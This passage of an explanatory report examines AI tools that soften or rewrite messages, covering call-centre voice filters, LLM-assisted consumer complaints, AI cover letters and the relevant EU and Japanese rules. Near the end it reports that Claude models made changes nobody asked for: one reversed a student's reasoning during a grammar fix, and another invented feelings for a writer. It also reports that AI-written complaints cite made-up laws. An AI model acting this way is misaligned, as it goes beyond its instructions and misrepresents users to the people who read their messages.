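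Sales per hour also measures only the seller's side. A customer who hears an added smile may mistake it for a sign that the agent is friendly or confident in the offer. Any customers who bought for that reason were worse informed than they would have been with the real voice, while any sales that came from clearer speech benefited both sides. The test combined the two changes, so it doesn't show how much of the 3% to 6% increase came from each.

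Accent conversion, which makes an agent abroad sound American, is already common. *Contact Centers Are Turning to AI Filters to Protect Staff* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that 12 of the 20 largest customer-service outsourcing companies were altering their agents' voices this way. Sanas, which sells the software, says it has reduced abuse and cut staff turnover by as much as 50%, though that figure is the best result, not the typical one. The software could plausibly reduce abuse, since some customers are rude to people who sound foreign. It also removes almost no useful information, because customers can't tell from an accent whether an agent can fix their broadband. But it hides prejudice from view and puts the burden of changing on agents, who did nothing wrong.

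### What abusive calls do to staff

Abuse of service workers is common. Lu's *Japan telecoms giant creates AI filter that calms angry customer voices* cites a 2024 survey by the trade union UA Zensen of about 30,000 people in service and other sectors, in which 46.8% had faced anger or intimidation from customers in the previous two years. The survey covered shop staff as well as call-centre workers, so the rate in call centres may be higher or lower. In the United States, according to Mitchell, 43% of customers admitted in 2023 to raising their voices over their most serious problem, up from 35% in 2015.

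Japanese contact centres also have high staff turnover, at about 30% a year compared with 8.7% for employees overall, according to a telemarketing company cited by SoftBank (2025). Some workers leave because of abuse, but low pay, repetitive work and awkward hours presumably account for many departures too, so the comparison can't show how many would stay if callers sounded calmer.

The harm done by a shouting voice is also hard to separate from the harm done by the words. Edwards quotes Christine Stewart, who handled customer service for Skype as a contractor. She described being called the C-word, and described customers who tell operators they're worthless. SoftVoice would deliver both insults in a gentler tone, which might make them easier to bear or might not help at all. The operators Lee and colleagues interviewed did complain about the voices themselves, so a filter would probably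 help some of them, mainly on calls where the customer is loud but not insulting.

Stewart also complained about management. When Stewart told a supervisor about abuse, the supervisor said to calm the customer down. A filter would have made that instruction easier to follow, and perhaps easier for the supervisor to give.

### Warnings, volume limits and ending the call

Companies have other ways to protect their staff, and these differ in what they stop and in what the operator can no longer hear.

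| Measure | Effect on shouting | Effect on insults | Must someone judge the caller abusive? | What the company may lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice filter | Softens it | None | No, but the software must judge the voice | Part of the tone signal |
| Volume limit | Makes it quieter | None | No | Differences in loudness above the limit |
| Warning | May stop it | May stop them | Yes | The complaint, if the caller gives up |
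| Ending the call | Stops it | Stops them | Yes | The rest of the complaint |

A volume limit, the most modest of these, keeps a scream from hurting the operator's ears but doesn't change its pitch or roughness, so the operator can still hear that the caller is screaming. Most of the workers Lee and colleagues interviewed wanted automatic volume control. For operators whose main problem is loudness, a limit seems the obvious thing to try before a full filter.

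Ending the call is the only measure that reliably stops verbal abuse, and a rule that lets operators do it costs almost nothing. The rule depends on the line that SoftBank's official found hard to draw. A company can make mistakes less harmful by having the operator warn the caller first and by letting the caller write in afterwards. Edwards mentions a 2021 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that some operators had instructions never to hang up, however abusive the caller. An employer with such a policy could use a voice filter to justify keeping it.

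Employers can also collect evidence of abuse rather than filter it out. In April 2026 the railway company Odakyu issued 90 wearable cameras to staff across its 70 stations, according to AdverTimes. In about the first month the company recorded no incidents of the kind it tracks, though it says it can't tell whether the cameras were the reason. Staff said they felt safer. Recording callers' original voices might have a similar effect in call centres, especially if the company tells callers at the start.

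Voice filters don't address why customers are angry. In a survey on abuse at enquiry desks, which ASCII.jp reported as *問い合わせ窓口業務におけるカスタマーハラスメント実態調査*, the most common cause given (47.1%) was the company's own conduct, namely passing callers between departments and keeping them waiting. The survey came from a vendor of phone systems, which has a commercial interest in this result, but the result is plausible.

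A filter could make this problem easier to ignore, as some of the critics Edwards quoted feared. Operators are often the first to notice when a new billing system infuriates customers, and they may take longer to notice if every caller sounds only a little annoyed. But the software has to measure the anger in a voice before reducing it, so a company could save those measurements and give managers a weekly count of angry calls by product and waiting time.

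## Complaints, job applications and moderated conversations

A call centre that records a caller's original voice can later check what its filter hid. Most records of altered messages don't allow this. A regulator's database holds the complaint it received, and a freelance website holds the cover letter the applicant sent, but neither holds what the person would have written alone. Researchers can see whether outcomes changed as AI writing tools spread, and whether readers began to treat messages differently, but they have to infer what the unaltered message would have achieved, usually by comparing the altered one with somebody else's.

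### How many complaints AI helps to write

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, passes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus to the companies concerned and publishes a database of them. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, analysed 687,241 complaints. They estimated the share of all the text that a language model had written or substantially changed, without classifying individual complaints. The estimate rose from 1.5%, the method's false-alarm rate, to 15.3% by August 2023 and 17.7% a year later.

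*The adoption and efficacy of large language models* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) puts the share at 9.8% in March 2024. This figure is probably lower because the study used a commercial detector and counted only complaints flagged with at least 99% confidence. Nobody seems to have published a later estimate, and a good one would now be hard to make.

One obstacle to measuring AI use in complaints is that many people submit copied letters. *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (2026), by the fraud researcher Frank McKenna, compared 3.8 million published complaints with one another, in an analysis that Claude Fable 5 helped to prepare and write. Three in five of those from 2025 matched another complaint word for word, and a quarter of all those ever published came from 204 letters. If 10,000 people submit the same letter, a detector counts 10,000 AI-assisted complaints or 10,000 human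 ones, depending on whether AI or a person wrote it, and neither number would measure how consumers write.

Copying may already have affected the older estimates. Liang and colleagues estimated the AI share in 2024 at 29.2% in Arkansas, 17.4% in California and 2.6% in West Virginia. They suggest the smaller states' figures may be noisy, but Arkansas had 7,376 complaints, which should keep chance variation small. A few firms sending batches of similar letters could produce the same gap.

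The other obstacle is that the CFPB stopped publishing complainants' own accounts on 14 August 2026. CFPB (2026) explained that publishing them had minimal use and that they present only one side of a dispute. JD Supra's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026) reports that the lenders' trade association, AFSA, had asked the bureau not to publish them. The law still requires the database itself, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026). Outsiders can therefore still count new complaints, but they can't read what the complainants wrote or judge its tone.

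### Whether AI-assisted complaints win more often

Shin and colleagues looked at 244,407 complaints from December 2022 to March 2024. Companies gave relief, meaning money or another remedy such as a corrected credit record, in response to 49.3% of the complaints that a detector marked as AI-written and 39.9% of those it marked as human-written.

People who use AI may, for example, be more persistent or have stronger cases than people who don't, so this gap of 9.4 percentage points doesn't show that AI caused the better results. The researchers tried to address this problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that make people more likely to use AI but don't otherwise affect whether they get relief. If complaints from places with more of such a factor also do better, AI is the only available explanation.

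Their two instruments were the shares of households with internet access and of residents who speak a language other than English at home, measured in the complainant's postal area before ChatGPT existed. Both predicted AI use. The researchers first estimated how likely each complaint was to involve AI, given its area, date, product and type of problem. They then estimated how AI use affected relief, controlling for the part of AI use that the first step hadn't predicted, the area's income and education, and a numerical summary of what the complaint was about. The estimated gain was 6.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9).

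The method fails if, for instance, companies treat people from immigrant neighbourhoods differently for reasons unrelated to AI. To check, Shin and colleagues ran the same comparison on 624,588 complaints filed before ChatGPT's release, when the instruments should have had no effect on relief, and found no significant effect.

That check is weaker than it seems, because the instruments change AI use only slightly. By the paper's estimates, the odds of AI use are about 3% higher in an area where the share of residents speaking another language is 10 percentage points higher. If 5% of complaints elsewhere involve AI, the share in that area would be about 0.14 percentage points higher. With a gain of 6.9 percentage points per AI-assisted complaint, this would raise the area's relief rate by about 0.01 percentage points. The check on older complaints could have missed a direct effect more than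 ten times that size.

Such a small difference in AI use also couldn't normally produce an estimate this precise. Much of the precision probably comes from the mathematical form the researchers assumed. The 6.9 points are better read as the raw gap after careful adjustment than as the result of a natural experiment.

### Clarity or hidden differences

The researchers' controlled experiments are better evidence that presentation matters. Across three of them, 1,010 people imagined handling complaints and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to offer money. Each person rated several complaints drawn at random from real complaints and versions that ChatGPT had edited to be clearer, more coherent or more professional. Nobody saw both the original and an edited version of the same complaint.

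Editing raised the ratings by 0.31 points among ordinary participants and 0.32 among people who had worked in finance. Both gains were more than half the 0.53-point gap in a pilot study between complaints that had won money from a company and complaints that hadn't. In the last experiment, where the edited complaints were no longer than the originals, the gain fell to 0.17, so some of the earlier effect may have come from length.

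Clarity alone can therefore help a complaint, but the experiments don't show how much of the 9.4-point gap in the real records it explains. The participants rated how likely they were to pay, whereas real companies gave money in under 1% of cases in 2025 and some other remedy in 37%, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). A real complaint handler can also look up the customer's account, which should make the writing matter less.

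Hidden differences between people who used AI and those who didn't could make AI look more or less effective than it is. A credit repair firm, which disputes entries on people's credit records for a fee, might use AI and also know which disputes succeed, making AI look more effective. Shin and colleagues' model instead implies that people who used AI would have done worse than others without it, so AI would be helping people whose valid complaints companies used to dismiss. This conclusion depends on the same instruments. Shin and colleagues can't follow individual consumers through the data, and they acknowledge that AI may have brought in people who would never otherwise have complained.

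If clarity accounts for much of the gain, poor writing was obscuring the complaints and companies now understand them better. The pilot work suggests that people want this from the tools. When asked what they would improve in a complaint, participants rated clarity highest (3.78), well above assertiveness (3.05) and politeness (2.86). A model that also removes the writer's anger is making a change that most of them didn't particularly ask for.

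None of this shows whether companies have become worse at spotting urgent complaints. The relief rate could rise even if companies took longer to reach people in serious trouble, such as those about to lose a home. To find out, a researcher would need to identify those complainants and check whether companies reached them later than before.

### When an AI system decides the complaint

Some companies now use language models to sort and settle complaints, so the reader may be a model too. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) had two models rewrite CFPB complaints in 36 styles, meant to sound like writers of different ages, places, education and social status, without changing the facts. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each option, then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment.

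On 1,000 complaints Priest held out for the final test, older, college-educated and higher-status styles did slightly better. No system's rate of awarding money differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. All three systems responded at least 49 times more strongly to a change in the facts, such as a documented bank error, than to style.

Two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Most of the variation in Jev's output came from arbitrary factors, such as which model had rewritten the complaint or the order in which the options appeared. A polite or educated style therefore gives a complainant little reliable advantage, but rewording a complaint can still change the outcome more or less at random.

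Priest also tested rewriting each complaint in one plain, neutral and polite style before deciding it, which a company could do with every complaint it receives. With GPT-4o-mini, this cut the advantage of educated styles by 94% and that of high-status styles by 87%, and the system remained about as sensitive to the facts. But the rewriting reversed two of Jev's group differences and didn't make individual decisions more consistent.

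Complainants with less education might reasonably want such a system. Its drawbacks depend on whether a decision needs more than the facts in the complaint. A customer's tone has no bearing on whether a bank charged a fee twice, but it sometimes helps show whether the customer can wait three weeks for an answer. The study didn't test that. Rewriting also risks changing the facts. Two AI auditors checked samples of rewritten complaints. One judged that 3.3% contained a change that could matter to the outcome, and the other judged that 11.7% did.

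### More complaints, each worth less as evidence

Companies and regulators learn from how many people complain as well as from what each person writes. Complaints to the CFPB rose from 352,400 in 2019 to 6.6 million in 2025, when 88% were about credit reporting. The CFPB says credit repair firms and others misuse the system, and companies returned about 470,000 complaints that year as suspected fraud. One credit bureau made over 90% of those returns, so the figure partly reflects how one company chooses to respond.

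It isn't clear how much of this growth AI caused, since people can copy a letter without a language model. But AI makes it easier to produce a letter that doesn't look copied, which would defeat the simplest check for duplicates.

European offices link their increases in complaints more directly to AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. It rejected most of them as inadmissible.

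Complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU administration, rose by 54% to 3,490 in 2025, partly because chatbots were suggesting the Ombudsman to people who asked for help, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026). Inquiries rose by only 19%, to 492, so there were about 14 for every 100 complaints, down from 18 in 2024. The average complaint may have become less likely to point to something worth investigating, or the office may have lacked the staff to open more inquiries.

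*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) distinguishes an increase in the number of requests from an increase in the complexity of each one. Limiting how many requests a person can send helps only with the first. The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service faces the second, and told the consumer group Which? that AI-written complaints often cite invented laws and rulings and are causing delays (Lipson, *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*). An official takes longer to deal with a false legal argument than with an angry paragraph.

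The number of messages also used to be a rough measure of how much people cared, because each one took some effort. mySociety, a British civic technology charity, warns in *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) that this measure will become less reliable as more people use AI. A council that receives 500 objections to a planning application can no longer assume that 500 people each spent time writing one.

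*Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI* (Brennan, 2026) reports that Ireland's data protection commissioners are asking people to "submit something short and to the point". They want to save time, but shorter complaints might also restore some of the writers' own tone, since people are more likely to write three sentences themselves than three pages.

### How cover letters lost their value

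A complaint handler mainly needs the facts. A client choosing a freelancer also wants to know whether they'll do the job well, which the freelancer can't easily prove. A letter written for a specific job used to be a signal of this, because careless applicants wouldn't take the trouble to write one.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this on Freelancer.com, where clients advertise small jobs and freelancers reply with a price and a short proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT.

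To measure how well each proposal fitted the job, they had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick mark it 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five asked whether the writer had engaged with this particular job, and four asked about general qualities such as grammar and relevant experience. The marks combine into a score out of 18:

score = 18/28 × (2 × total of the five job-specific marks + total of the four general marks)

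A proposal nearly identical to another from the same worker got zero for its job-specific marks. A flawless letter pasted from an earlier application would therefore score 5.1, just below the average of 5.2 before ChatGPT.

In that earlier period, a letter one standard deviation better improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as lowering the price by about $26, on bids of between $30 and $250. Clients may have cared about the letters because they signaled effort. In the site's click data, workers who spent longer between opening the advertisement and applying wrote letters that scored higher and were more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average time was only about a minute and a half, so very little effort was enough to make the signal useful.

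In April 2023 the site gave paying members a button that writes proposals for them. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average. By the last months of the data, a better proposal was worth only as much as a price cut of about $15, and its score no longer predicted whether the worker would earn five stars.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of all letters | 5.2 | 7.5 |
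| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Price cut worth as much as a letter one standard deviation better | $26 | $15 |
| Extra chance of a five-star job per point of score | 1.7 points | none found |

Time spent on the application still predicted good work almost as well as before. But clients could no longer infer that time from the letter, because people who used the button and spent longer tended to submit letters that scored slightly lower.

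The letters' scores were more spread out than before, so this loss differs from the one Chen and Chen found, where polishing turned hostile and mild comments into nearly the same text. A client could still tell a well-fitted letter from a poor one, but the difference now depended largely on who had used the AI tool, which the client couldn't see.

Much else changed over the period these comparisons cover, including the number of applicants per job, which rose from about 29 to 63. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) has a better comparison, because only members on certain plans could use the button. It compares workers who gained access with workers who didn't, using 5.8 million bids on web-programming and marketing jobs over eight months in 2023.

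Access to the tool made letters fit the advertisement more closely, by 0.16 standard deviations on average and by 1.31 for those who used it. Workers who had previously written the most generic letters gained the most. Across the market, the correlation between a well-fitted letter and a reply from the client fell by 52%. The drop occurred within the first month and also affected letters written without the tool. Applicants who still wrote each letter by hand lost part of the credit for it, because clients couldn't tell which letters were handwritten and which were generated. Experienced clients discounted the letters more than new clients did.

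### Who got hired instead

The best-known result from this research comes from a simulation of hiring without application letters, in which clients hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT, in which able workers find it easier to write good letters and clients know this. They estimated each worker's ability and costs from the price bid and the time spent applying, then removed the letters and calculated whom clients would choose.

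In the simulation, clients fall back on price and on what they can see in a worker's profile, which explains only an estimated 3% of the differences in ability. Choosing on price favors weaker workers, because able workers tend to have somewhat higher costs and can't afford to bid as low. Average wages fall by 5%, and workers as a group lose about 4% of their gains from the market. Clients end up about as well off as before, because they get weaker workers for less money.

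The real market hasn't clearly moved that far. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the overall number of interviews, hires or completed jobs in the months after the button arrived. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the share of jobs that went to the lowest bidder fell from 24% to 16%, although having twice as many bidders would lower that share anyway. The simulation also assumes that letters carry no information, whereas clients were still giving them some weight in 2024.

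Clients adapted by giving more weight to past work, which is harder to fake than a letter. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between a worker's reputation score on the site and getting a reply rose by 22%. This favours people who already have a record over beginners, for whom a good letter used to be one of the few ways to stand out. A count of hires wouldn't show this, because the same number of jobs would go to more established people.

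The time workers spend editing may still carry some of the signal that letters gave before the tool. Most workers sent the tool's draft with little or no change. When the same worker spent longer than usual on a draft, each extra standard deviation of editing time was associated with a 0.29 percentage point higher chance of an offer, about two-thirds of the average offer rate for letters written with the tool. The editing may not be the cause, since workers may also take more care over jobs that suit them.

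If everyone uses AI, the effects on cover letters and complaints differ. Applicants compete for one job, so a better cover letter helps only if the others are worse. A company can correct every wrong credit record it hears about, so one person's clearer complaint doesn't have to hurt anyone else's, unless the complaints compete for something scarce, such as an official's time. Shin and colleagues measured gains from AI when at most a tenth of complaints looked AI-written, and those gains may shrink as companies start to discount polished complaints.

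### Asking people to reconsider

The least intrusive moderation tools leave the wording to the writer. In 2021 Twitter began asking people who were about to post an offensive reply whether they wanted to revise it. It reported that 34% of those who saw the prompt changed the reply or didn't send it. In a randomised experiment on Twitter that Matthew Katsaros, Kathy Yang and Lauren Fratamico published in 2022, people who got such prompts posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than people who didn't.

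The effect was small, but random assignment makes the finding more reliable than most evidence about altered messages. People who had seen a prompt also wrote fewer offensive tweets later, and their prompted tweets drew fewer offensive replies. Readers presumably lost little information about the sender's attitude. A person who thinks better of an insult has changed their mind, at least a little, and the milder tweet reflects that. Someone who sends the insult despite a prompt has shown more hostility than someone who never saw one, so the prompt can even make the remaining insults more informative.

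The experiment counted offensive tweets, so it can't show what happened to the feelings or information behind them. Some of the unsent replies were probably pointless abuse, but others may have been the only objection anyone was going to make.

### Rephrased chat and missing reports

Roblox's chat rephrasing differs because the platform chooses the new wording. The announcement of the feature includes no measurement of its effect on players' behavior, and counting abuse reports could mislead. Suppose players send 1,000 abusive messages a day and recipients report 10% of them. If the software makes each message milder and recipients then report only 6%, reports fall from 100 to 60, a 40% drop, even though players behave no better.

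Roblox can avoid this mistake because it has the original messages. It could count how many of them break its rules before and after the change, or switch rephrasing off for a random set of chats. Outsiders can do neither because they would see only the reports, which depend on the altered text.

The safety risk depends on whether the software changes more than the swearing. If a player writes a threat containing an obscenity and the filter removes only the obscenity, the recipient can still recognise the threat, but they may not if the filter rewrites the whole sentence to sound civil. Nobody seems to have published a confirmed case of this on a live platform, but such cases would rarely come to light because a recipient who never saw the original wouldn't know to complain. The nearest evidence is from the HateBuffer experiment, in which people who later saw the original wording wanted to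 delete some comments they had kept.

### Messages between separated parents

Softening that obscures a threat would matter most in apps for separated parents, because the messages may end up in court. But the case for softening is also strong there, because these parents often have to stay in contact with someone they would rather avoid. A parent who dreads opening each message may miss the one about a child's medicine.

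OurFamilyWizard's ToneMeter, like Twitter's prompt, leaves the choice of wording to the user, so a judge can still see what a parent was willing to send. But a year of civil messages used to be evidence that a parent could stay calm under provocation, and it may now be evidence only that the parent accepts ToneMeter's suggestions. That is still useful to know, because a parent who keeps accepting them spares the other parent a good deal of hostility.

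BestInterest softens messages on the receiving side, which carries a different risk. If one parent writes, "Be late again and you won't see them at Christmas," the app might show the other parent a request to be on time for pick-ups. The request fairly summarises what the sender wants, but it omits a threat to withhold the children, which a lawyer would want to know about and which might affect what the recipient does next. If the app stores the original, the lawyer can find it later, provided that somebody thinks to look. The recipient is best placed to recognise a familiar pattern of threats, but is also the person least likely to think of checking the original.

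Neither company appears to have published a controlled study of its tool. Even if a good study found fewer arguments or fewer returns to court, the reason would be unclear. The parents might be getting on better, or one of them might no longer be seeing the messages that would have sent them back to court. To tell which, a researcher would have to read the original messages.

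## Rules on disclosure, fidelity and keeping the original

Companies that soften messages between other people mostly decide for themselves whether to tell anyone about the changes and whether to keep the original. Laws that took effect in the European Union and Japan during 2026 limit some of those choices, although EU legislators were mainly concerned with deepfakes and Japanese legislators with abusive customers.

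### What people accept

Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier (2021), in *The shallow of your smile*, asked 303 people in France to imagine a device called MyVoicePlus, worn in the ear and on the throat, that changes the emotion in a voice as someone speaks. It could alter the wearer's voice or the voices they heard. Each participant read 12 scenarios, such as a depressed patient using the device to sound more enthusiastic to relatives, and rated each one from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 9 (totally acceptable).

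When everyone knew about the device, the average rating was 6.49, well above the neutral point of 5. People were slightly more comfortable with reducing anxiety (6.8) or anger (6.5) than with adding a smile (6.3). The rating was still 6.08 when wearers hid the device from the people they talked to. But it fell to 3.3 when a doctor or coach hid the alteration from the wearer, even though the researchers had told participants that secrecy made the device work better.

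A caller whose voice a company softens seems to be in the same position as that wearer. However, in one of the scenarios, which CNRS News' *The unforeseen acceptance of deepfakes* also describes, the wearer was a call centre operator, and the device made angry customers less taxing to listen to. Participants thought it acceptable to hide the device from others, including the customer.

About half the participants imagined being the wearer's conversation partner, and they tolerated secrecy as much as those who imagined wearing the device. This is some evidence that callers wouldn't mind the secrecy. But the published averages combine all 12 scenarios, and the call-centre scenario mentions a benefit to the operator and no drawback for the caller. Someone who learned that the filter might make an urgent call sound routine could well answer differently.

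The participants were also mostly students, with an average age of 25.7, and those more familiar with science fiction were more accepting of the device. Aucouturier has a commercial interest through Alta Voce. The survey is therefore a weak basis for assuming that a 70-year-old in Osaka would agree to a filter.

### What EU law requires companies to disclose

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that supply generative AI systems to mark the output in a form that software can detect. It exempts tools that assist with standard editing and tools that don't substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain which tools the Commission considers exempt, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

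Grammar correction, "minor stylistic polishing" and AI translation are exempt from marking. Summaries need a mark, as does rewriting that changes a text's style, structure and meaning beyond minor corrections. This distinction fits Chen and Chen's measurements fairly well. But a user's request doesn't determine whether the result needs a mark. Models differ so much in how heavily they polish that the same button might produce text that needs a mark in one product but not in another.

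The mark is of little use to the person reading the message. It is invisible without a detection tool, and the Commission treats disclosure as happening when someone decides to check. It also shows only that an AI system generated or altered the text, since suppliers don't have to record what changed. A reader who found the mark on a polite complaint couldn't tell whether the original had been furious.

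Visible labels are compulsory only for deepfakes and for published text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The Commission says that private correspondence, including work correspondence, and messages inside an organisation don't count as published. An email from a personal agent to a human reader still needs the invisible mark, but messages between agents don't if no person sees them. In a chain of relays like those Ghafouri and Ferrara tested, only the last message might therefore have to carry the mark.

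The Act's separate duty to disclose emotion recognition matters more for voice filters. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, and organisations that use it must tell the people exposed to it, at the latest when the exposure begins. A spoken notice at the start of a call would be enough. A filter that detects anger in a caller's voice before softening it would probably count, but the company would only have to say that it was using emotion recognition, not why, or that the operator hears an altered voice.

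| Alteration | What the EU rules seem to require | Who learns about it |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar check on an email | Nothing | The sender, who asked for it |
| Rewriting an email in another style | An invisible mark, added by the tool's supplier | A recipient who runs a detection tool |
| AI summary of an email thread | The same mark | The reader, who probably knows already |
| Volume limit on a phone line | Nothing | Nobody, unless the company tells them |
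| Voice filter that detects anger | Notice that emotion recognition is in use | The caller, but only about the detection |

The last two rows are an interpretation, because the European Commission's examples of audio deepfakes don't include a filtered phone call. In the closest example, software evens out the volume of a radio broadcast, which the Commission says is not a deepfake if the speakers' words and "their way of speaking" stay the same. A filter that turns shouting into calm speech changes the way someone speaks.

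Even so, the rule on deepfakes would do little for callers, because it protects listeners from mistaking the audio for the real thing, and the operator already knows about the filter. It could matter more for recordings, if a manager or judge later heard the softened version with nothing to show that it was softened.

It is too early to know what difference these rules make. A 2026 EU regulation gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to mark their output, so most writing assistants have only just come under the rule. The same regulation postponed the Act's stricter requirements for high-risk uses, which include emotion recognition, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, but it didn't postpone the duty to notify people.

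### Reading emotions at work

The EU goes further for employees. The AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, as the law firm Wiggin explains. This ban has applied since February 2025. The Commission's examples include a call centre that tracks its employees' anger with webcams and voice recognition, according to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* by the law firm CMS.

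The ban doesn't cover customers. According to CMS, the Commission considers call centres that track customers' emotions by voice to be outside the ban, and Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* reads the rule the same way. A company may therefore detect a caller's anger in order to soften it, if it gives notice. The software would have to analyse only the caller's voice, because checking the operator's voice for anger too would probably be illegal.

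Oddly, the rule makes it legally simpler for employers who want to protect their staff to change a customer's voice than to check on the operator listening to it. They can lawfully measure how upset customers sound and make them sound less so, but they can use operators' voices to detect who is close to breaking down only if they can show a medical or safety purpose. The ban exists because employers could use the readings against staff, which seems a good reason. CMS notes that detecting physical states such as fatigue is allowed.

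Neither the ban nor the duty to notify covers written messages, because text isn't biometric data. A company can score the anger in every email it receives without telling the writers. Writers therefore have less protection than callers, even though a rewrite can change their words as well as their tone.

### Japan's duty on employers

Japanese law addresses the subject through worker protection. Article 33 of the relevant act, which Fukuoka Prefecture reprints, requires companies to protect staff from customer conduct that goes beyond what society accepts and harms their working environment. The guideline from Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare (2026) details this duty and has applied since 1 October 2026.

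It explicitly protects complaints, treating one made in a socially acceptable way as a legitimate request rather than harassment. When employers judge whether a customer went too far, they should consider the whole situation, including whether poor handling by the company or its staff provoked the outburst. A disabled customer's request that a company remove a barrier isn't harassment either.

A customer can be right about the bill and still be guilty of harassment, because an unacceptable manner is enough. The ministry's examples include intimidating staff by raising one's voice, asking the same question repeatedly, and keeping a worker on the phone for a long time. Someone who has rung five times about the same mistake may well do all of these. The employer then has to protect the worker and deal with the mistake, and a filter helps only with protecting the worker.

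The guideline doesn't mention AI or voice filters. The ministry's summary lists ten compulsory measures, such as setting a policy, giving workers somewhere to seek advice, investigating incidents and preventing them from happening again. Buying a filter satisfies none of these by itself. The ministry's examples of how to respond during an incident are more traditional: a manager takes over, somebody records the call, or the operator hangs up if the demands continue after a full explanation.

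A filter could even make it harder to establish what happened. The ministry suggests checking recordings as objective evidence, but a recording of only the softened voice would not help a worker who reports a customer for shouting.

The ministry also tells employers to fix problems with products or service that lead to an incident, and a filter could make such problems harder to notice. It warns them to take particular care where cutting off a service could endanger someone's life or health. On a gas company's emergency line, for example, hanging up on a shouting caller is a bad option, which makes a filter attractive. But missing the panic in a caller's voice would also do far more harm there than on a billing line.

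### What AI developers ask of their models

Neither set of laws deals with how faithfully a writing assistant should rewrite someone's message. The developers of the largest models have published their own standards for how their models should behave, though the models may not always meet them.

In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI made faithfulness to human intent the basis of its standards. Its models should normally treat a user's request as the best guide to what the user wants, within limits OpenAI sets. In its January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. It also expects Claude, like a conscientious professional, not to deceive other people on a user's behalf.

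Both standards count against changes that nobody asked for. Claude Haiku fell short of them when it was told only to fix a student's grammar and reversed the student's reasoning, as did Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it attributed feelings to a writer who had never mentioned them. The Sonnet test took place in March 2026, two months after Anthropic published its constitution.

Being faithful to the sender's intent can conflict with being faithful to the reader, most of all when the sender wants to hide something. An employee may want an email about a safety fault to sound relaxed to avoid annoying the boss. If a model rewrites it that way, it does what the employee asked, but the boss loses the sign that the matter is urgent.

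Anthropic's rule against deceiving other people could settle some of these conflicts, depending on what counts as deception. People don't usually accuse a secretary of lying for making a curt letter warmer than the person who signed it, but a secretary who falsely adds that the sender has lost sleep over the matter has gone too far. A reasonable rule would let a model change the wording as the user likes but never invent a feeling or a fact. That rule would still allow much of the loss that Chen and Chen measured, which came from deleting swear words and exclamation marks.

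The standards also give little help when someone other than the sender is giving the instructions. If a platform uses a model to rewrite its members' chat, the model mostly follows the platform's intent. The standards also don't apply to other companies' models, such as Llama, which removed the most tone in those tests.

### Possible rules and the objections to them

The simplest rule would be to tell both the sender and the receiver that software has altered a message. The objection in the case of polished emails is that people trust senders less when they learn about the AI, while the notice does little to recover the lost tone. This objection mostly disappears when a company chooses to filter its calls, because there is no reason to trust callers less for an alteration they didn't choose. The company could also give callers a notice they can act on: "Our operator will hear a calmer version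 of your voice. If your problem is urgent, please say so." Some people would claim urgency whatever their problem was, but callers who rely on tone to convey urgency would know to put it into words.

Operators also need to know which calls the system has softened. A simple light on the screen would show them when the filter is changing the caller's voice.

Letting the receiver reveal the original seems better still, and the moderators in HateBuffer liked having the option, though using it exposed them to the insult. A stronger objection applies to writing assistants. Many people soften an angry draft before sending it, and the recipient has no right to see the draft. The rule therefore makes sense only where the sender sent the original, as on a phone line, in a game chat or in an app that softens incoming messages.

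The same distinction applies to keeping an unaltered record. A company that alters messages could store the originals, restrict who may open them, and delete them once the time for disputing the call or the decision has passed. A supervisor could then check a harassment complaint, and a customer could show that an operator ignored an obvious emergency. SoftBank already offers call recording with its filter, so for some companies the rule might require only that the recording contain the original voice.

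Keeping the original raises a privacy objection, because a store of people at their angriest and most frightened is a tempting target for hackers, and an employer might search it for other purposes. The ministry in Japan reminds employers that data protection law applies to recordings, and EU data protection law limits how much personal data a company may keep and for how long. The company also controls the record and might produce it only when it helps the company's case. Giving the sender the right to ask for a copy would solve most of that problem.

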